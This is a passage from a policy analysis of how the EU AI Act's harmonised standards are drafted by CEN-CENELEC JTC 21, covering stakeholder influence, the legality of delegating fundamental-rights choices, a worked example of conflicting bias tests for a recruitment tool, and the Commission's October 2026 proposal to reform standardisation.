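| Formal vote | National bodies vote again, and Annex III organisations can comment and submit another Opinion | Does not take place if the enquiry vote is positive |

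People outside the committee lose the most, because the enquiry is their main chance to comment. If the vote was positive, their comments could not affect the first version, which companies might use for years. On 3 October, eleven days before the boards met, ANEC presented a checklist to help civil society groups judge at the enquiry whether a draft protects fundamental rights.

National bodies can usually approve a draft at the enquiry, attach their objections and see whether the final text deals with them. Under the accelerated procedure they still have one vote, but approval at the enquiry may be final, so a body that wants changes before publication has to vote against the draft.

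ETUC reported in the November issue of the newsletter that some working group experts had raised concerns about the decision. JTC 21's chair responded with an implementation plan meant to take those concerns into account. In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Smith described "heated debates" among experts over working methods, participation rules and governance. Smith, an Ada Lovelace interviewee, saw a real conflict between meeting the deadline and producing sound standards with broad support. He also called JTC 21 the largest and most inclusive committee that anyone in the standards community had seen.

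CEN and CENELEC defend the measures as exceptional and temporary, and say they consulted the Annex III organisations. They point out that the working groups see each draft before the enquiry, that the enquiry remains open to everyone, and that JTC 21 will start preparing the next version immediately after publication. This fairly answers the claim that the public can no longer comment. But if a comment that would have fixed a weak test has to wait for the second edition, job applicants don't benefit from it in the meantime.

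The committee may not have used the shortcut much. The timetable presented in Copenhagen a month later still included meetings to settle comments after the enquiry, though with strict time limits. For EN 18286, the one standard now in the Official Journal, the enquiry was due to close on 22 January 2026. The German standards body was still accepting comments on the draft in April, and the standard was adopted in July, so there was time to revise the text.

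### How much of the text participants changed

Giovannini and Saint-Aubin both described meagre results. ETUC commented on a 60-page standard and found its suggestions in a single footnote. ANEC spent six years on another standard and changed one line. But Filip, who worked for Huawei, said that even industry experts were "lucky" if their contributions filled one to three lines of the final text. If he is right, a footnote may be a normal result for anyone who isn't drafting the text.

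Counting lines is a poor measure of influence. One sentence could decide whether the maker of a CV-screening tool has to report error rates for men and women separately. A company may also not need to change a draft that already matches its practices. Some influence also occurs before a draft exists. Filip credited Saint-Aubin with shaping the agenda of an ISO working group, and comparing drafts would not reveal that.

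Giovannini describes a European lift standard for which representatives of five large manufacturers did most of the drafting. The group chose a colour contrast for the buttons that was too low for visually impaired people, and the Commission then declined to publish the standard's reference. The case suggests that companies can push a standard towards their own interests, and that the Commission's review can stop them. But it comes from another committee, and the Ada Lovelace Institute wrote in 2023 that nothing suggested JTC 21 was favouring existing industry practice in this way.

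More interviews would not necessarily settle the matter. *European standardization in flux* (Hennessy and Mügge, June 2026) drew on ten interviews, documents and conference observations. Most interviewees would speak freely only off the record, so Hennessy and Mügge could not attribute some claims. They found that the Commission participates actively in working group discussions, especially on fundamental rights. If a draft becomes more protective, a trade unionist may therefore credit the union's comments when the decisive push came from a Commission official.

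A better test would be to compare successive drafts with the comments on them to see whose proposals the working groups accepted. CEN and CENELEC keep their working documents confidential, so for now only insiders could do this.

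## Legal analyses of whether technical standards can settle fundamental-rights questions

Some legal scholars argue that a private committee should not settle questions about fundamental rights, whoever sits on it. Better funding for trade unions and consumer groups could make JTC 21 more balanced, but these scholars doubt that this would be enough.

### The delegation argument

The argument has four steps:

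1. In EU product law, legislators make the political choices and standards bodies work out the technical detail.
2. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are broad. Article 10 tells providers to examine their data for possible biases, but not how to measure bias or how much is too much.
3. Before a company can test a product against such a requirement, somebody has to fill these gaps, which means deciding how unequally a system may treat people.
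4. JTC 21 writes the standards, so a private committee makes that political decision.

*Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) made an early version of this argument about the Commission's original proposal, calling standardisation "arguably where the real rule-making in the Draft AI Act will occur". Companies may interpret the Act for themselves, but following a standard is cheaper and safer.

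Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius doubt that the division of labour between legislators and standards bodies was ever clean, since even a safety standard involves a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. If standards bodies have made value judgements about toys and machines for decades, a defender of the system can ask why AI should be different. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius answer that the Act brings in a broad range of fundamental rights, which this type of product law had not covered before.

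Some legal scholars also see a constitutional problem. Under the Meroni doctrine, which dates from two 1958 judgments, EU institutions may not delegate wide discretionary powers to outside bodies. The standards system has relied on treating standards as private documents that courts do not review. Once courts review them as law, it becomes harder to deny that the Commission has delegated rule-making to private bodies. In *James Elliott*, the Court of Justice accepted such review but left the system in place, citing the Commission's control over it. The system's legal defence therefore depends on whether the Commission controls the important choices in the standards.

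### A bias test with numbers

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and half of each group is qualified. A recruitment tool produces this result:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Shortlisted | 40 | 40 |
| Qualified but rejected | 14 of 50 (28%) | 26 of 50 (52%) |
| Unqualified but shortlisted | 4 of 50 (8%) | 16 of 50 (32%) |

The tool passes a test of equal selection rates because it shortlists 40% of each group. But it fails a test of equal error rates, because it rejects qualified women at almost twice the rate of qualified men and reaches 40% for women by shortlisting some who aren't qualified.

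A more accurate tool could pass both tests here, because men and women are equally qualified. Suppose instead that 60 of the men and 40 of the women are qualified. A perfectly accurate tool would shortlist 60 men and 40 women, and so fail the test of equal selection rates. To shortlist 50 of each, it would have to reject ten qualified men and shortlist ten unqualified women.

Better engineering can't remove this conflict. Suppose a tool shortlists a share *t* of qualified applicants and a share *f* of unqualified ones. If a share *p* of a group is qualified, the tool's selection rate for that group is *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*. Equal error rates mean that *t* and *f* are the same for men and women, so the gap between their selection rates is the difference in *p* multiplied by (*t* − *f*). When *p* differs, the gap closes only if *t* equals *f*, which makes the tool no better than selecting at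 random.

There is a case for each test. Equal error rates protect qualified applicants from a tool that judges their group less accurately, but the test depends on who counts as qualified. If the company bases this on its managers' past hiring decisions, it may carry over their prejudices. Equal selection rates avoid that problem but ignore real differences in qualifications. Somebody also has to decide how large a gap to allow, since no tool will produce exactly equal rates. Mathematicians can prove that the tests conflict, but not which one a job applicant is owed. A standards expert interviewed by the Ada Lovelace Institute objected to legislators leaving this kind of choice to a committee.

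### Who should choose the test

Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias*, doubt that JTC 21 can choose well. They describe a dilemma that other commentators had raised. The committee arguably lacks the legitimacy to decide for itself, but it may never find agreement among groups with conflicting interests, because even specialists disagree about how to detect and reduce bias. JTC 21 has already approved a technical report on data quality and a technical specification on unwanted bias. Neither is a harmonised standard, and according to Davis and Schmidt both avoid the hard question of what bias is and what to do about it.

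But they also see good reasons to use standards, such as legal certainty and access to technical expertise, and they admit that the arrangement is easier to criticise than to replace. They describe standards bodies as more agile than legislators. That is hard to believe in the case of the AI standards, because two deadlines have been missed.

Ho-Dac, a law professor who volunteers on the French standards body's AI committee, thinks standards should address fundamental rights. As Ho-Dac (2023) argues in *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence*, the Act treats harm to these rights as one of the risks that companies must reduce. A risk management standard that ignored them would omit part of what the Act requires. She does not see this as a retreat by legislators, because standards support the law and engineers can learn from them what it requires.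 She accepts some criticisms of the process and wants experts in fundamental rights to take part.

Consumer groups want legislators to settle fundamental-rights questions. In *For a ‘Standardisation Governance Act’* (2024), BEUC, the umbrella group for Europe's consumer organisations, and ANEC propose a list of subjects that harmonised standards may not address, including the definition or legal interpretation of ethical values and of rights in the EU Charter. The idea comes from a German standard on the principles of standardisation. They also want the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the Commission's impact assessments, to examine whether a proposed law is precise enough for standards bodies to work from, a test that Article 10 might well have failed.

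Ho-Dac and the consumer groups disagree less than they seem to. A standard could require a company to measure how its tool treats men and women without defining discrimination. Setting the largest acceptable difference is harder to separate from defining discrimination. A consumer lawyer might call a tolerance of ten percentage points an interpretation of the right to equal treatment, while an engineer might call it a parameter. A ban on standards defining rights would not settle which of them is correct.

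Karen Yeung, a law professor, and Patricia Shaw, who runs a consultancy, propose splitting the work between standards bodies and the Commission. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* summarises their 2025 report. Standards bodies would keep the work that is mainly about making products compatible or ensuring minimum levels of health and safety. The Commission would preside over common specifications for products that affect many kinds of people, especially where those people's interests conflict with the provider's or where the necessary safeguards are politically contested.

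Recruitment tools clearly belong on the Commission's track. AI in medical devices is harder to place, because it raises ordinary safety questions but may also work less well for some groups of patients. Yeung and Shaw acknowledge that somebody still has to work out the criteria for sorting products.

### How well the replies work

The European Commission is right that the committee needs industry expertise. Without people who understand how these systems work, it might require both bias tests at once and make compliance impossible. This is a reason for engineers to advise on the choice, but knowing how to measure an error rate doesn't qualify anyone to decide how large a gap between men and women is fair.

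Another reply is that standards can prescribe procedures and leave the values open. In *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, Bisconti and Galisai (2026) propose that general standards set out methods and the evidence companies must produce, while separate "profiles" for each sector set thresholds. They point out that a miss rate tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. The Joint Research Centre similarly thought that standards might be unable to fix accuracy thresholds for every system, and should instead ensure that the thresholds a company picks are "demonstrably appropriate".

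For the recruitment tool, a procedural standard could require the vendor to run both tests, record the results and justify which one it relied on. This would be better than not testing the tool at all, but it leaves the choice to the vendor or to whoever writes the recruitment profile, possibly another standards committee. If the standard accepts any justification, the vendor can pick whichever test its tool passes and still claim the presumption of conformity, but if it rules some out, the committee is still making a value judgement.

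The Commission's checklist adds to the difficulty. Its rule against arbitrary choices is a reason not to let vendors pick the test, but standards should also avoid interpreting legal requirements, which is a reason not to specify the test in the standard.

Defenders of the system also rely on the Commission's review of the drafts. In February 2025, the European Commission criticised the drafts' structure, scope and level of detail. These are serious drafting problems, but they don't show whether anyone questioned how the drafts handled bias or other rights issues. To explain why it could review the drafts in-house, the Commission cites its technical knowledge of AI and experience with standardisation, but not expertise in fundamental rights.

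The consumer groups ANEC and BEUC proposed replacing the outside consultants who normally check draft standards for the Commission with a Standardisation Scrutiny Board that would have a wider range of skills, including law and sociology. The board would publish its assessments and could reject a draft if a single company had had too much weight in the discussions. Between 2016 and 2020, the consultants gave a positive assessment in fewer than 28% of cases across all sectors. The groups cite this as evidence that the system works badly, but it also shows that the consultants were not approving drafts automatically. For the AI standards, the Commission has already replaced the consultants with its own staff.

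Even with a more expert review, the Commission could not reject a draft merely because it preferred another lawful bias test. Officials may have more influence while the working groups are drafting the text, and Hennessy and Mügge found them active on fundamental rights at that stage. Their involvement weakens the claim that private parties decide alone, but the public can't follow the working groups' discussions.

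Parliament and member states can object to a standard, but as Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out, this gives Parliament no binding veto. Objectors must also argue that the standard does not fully satisfy the legal requirements, so a government that simply considered a different bias test fairer would have a weak case. Ho-Dac adds that the EU courts can hear challenges connected with this procedure, but they too would ask whether the standard is lawful.

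Equality law may be a better safeguard than any of these. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (Lewis, Lasek-Markey et al., 2025) lists the EU directives against discrimination that apply alongside the Act. A presumption of conformity with the AI Act does not protect an employer from a claim under those directives. A woman whom the tool rejected could still sue for sex discrimination, and a judge rather than JTC 21 would have the final say on what discrimination means. But she would first have to suspect that something was wrong, and by then the standard might have shaped many companies' tools.

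### Common specifications

Article 41 of the Act already provides a legal basis for Yeung and Shaw's alternative, and one of the grounds for using it is that the standards do not sufficiently address fundamental rights. The Commission adopts common specifications as implementing acts, after a vote by a committee of member state representatives. This would put public authorities in charge of the bias test, although Parliament would have no veto either. Common specifications also bind companies more tightly than standards. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius noted that, under the 2021 proposal, a company that did not follow them had to show that its own solution was equivalent.

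The European Commission had no plans for any in February 2026, but said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps that late standards leave, and would reconsider if the finished standards were unsatisfactory.

Later events give little reason to think this position has changed. The postponement of the high-risk rules made a substitute less urgent, and the Commission has since accepted EN 18286. Standards on harder subjects, such as data quality and bias, are still to come. The Commission would have to reconsider if it found one of them inadequate, or if CEN and CENELEC failed to deliver it.

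Common specifications also have drawbacks. Kommerskollegium, the Swedish trade authority, warns in *Common Specifications* that the question of copyright is unresolved. It also sees a risk of fragmentation if the EU extends common specifications to more laws before reforming the standards system as a whole.

### International standards as a test of content

JTC 21 can directly adopt AI standards from a joint subcommittee of the international bodies ISO and IEC, which has been developing them since 2018. The Vienna Agreement between CEN and ISO and the Frankfurt Agreement between CENELEC and IEC govern this relationship and allow the European and international bodies to develop a standard together, with either side leading. World Trade Organization rules favour international standards because differing national ones can obstruct trade.

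Many European standards are already identical to international ones. According to ANEC and BEUC, this was true of 34% of CEN's publications and 74% of CENELEC's in early 2023. Of CENELEC's 1,314 harmonised standards, which support EU law, 721 were identical to IEC publications and another 194 drew on them.

National bodies from around the world take part in ISO and IEC, so an American or Chinese company can work there through its home country's standards body, which has no vote in CEN or CENELEC. The EU's 2022 amendment on foreign influence does not prevent this, because it covers voting but not drafting. Lewis and colleagues fear that the global membership further dilutes the influence of weaker European participants, such as small firms and campaign groups. ANEC and BEUC want the Commission to be able to require that a standard be drafted only in Europe.

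Bisconti and Galisai favour importing international clauses wherever possible so that companies selling in several markets can follow one set of rules, which would help European exporters as well as American firms. They accept that Europe needs its own precise text where EU law has no international counterpart. Fundamental rights are an obvious case. Lewis and colleagues report that the standards bodies' guidelines keep legal compliance out of their standards, and that ethics and fundamental rights appear only in technical reports with no binding requirements.

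The European Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 for quality management because of the standard's purpose and its concept of risk. ISO's general guidance defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which in a company's management system are the company's own, whereas the AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity.

Suppose the recruitment tool wrongly rejects hundreds of qualified women who never find out. The vendor faces little risk to its objectives, since nobody sues and its clients still fill their vacancies. Under the Act's definition, the risk is high because the harm is likely and serious. A vendor could manage the risk to its objectives very well and still neglect the risk to applicants.

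JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 for quality management instead, so the Commission's control worked in this case. But officials could find the mismatch by comparing the standard with the Act. It would be much harder to reject an international standard that had the right purpose but set a lenient bias test.

### The October 2026 proposal

On 6 October 2026, the Commission announced a proposal to replace the EU's standardisation law, Regulation 1025/2012 (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, 2026). In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026), Adach lists uncertainty about the legal status of harmonised standards among the problems that led to the proposal. Adach writes for OpenForum Europe, which promotes open-source software and welcomed the proposal.

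The proposal could change who drafts standards. *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), from the Greek open-standards site Ανοιχτά πρότυπα και άδειες, explains that the Commission could send requests to standards organisations other than CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that other organisations could contribute where needs are urgent or highly specialised, and that companies could use interim documents to support their claims of conformity before a full standard is ready. The Commission expects its measures to cut the average time for a standard from six years to four.

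More drafting bodies would give the Commission more choice but would not resolve the delegation argument, because another private organisation would be no more entitled to choose the bias test. EUbusiness describes common specifications under the proposal as "a targeted fallback measure", whereas Yeung and Shaw suggest making them the normal route for contested subjects. The EUbusiness summary also does not mention excluding any subjects from standardisation, which the consumer groups wanted.

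The proposal goes further on openness. It would require standards bodies to publish a list of the stakeholders who take part in developing each standard, according to Ανοιχτά πρότυπα και άδειες. For JTC 21, these lists could supply much of the information that Corporate Europe Observatory had to look for on LinkedIn, and they fit the European Ombudsman's November request for more transparency. The proposal would also strengthen the duty to ensure that small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities can participate effectively, and provide free access to standards that support EU law.

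The small-business association SMEunited warned in *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), a press release on EUbusiness, that the proposal could reduce small firms' role in standardisation to supporting EU legislation. It has since joined SBS and a builders' federation in SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), published on 3 December. The paper welcomes the proposal's objectives but calls for stronger representation of small firms.

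Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the text. The Commission's request for the AI standards expires in February 2027, so JTC 21 will probably write most of its first set under the existing rules.
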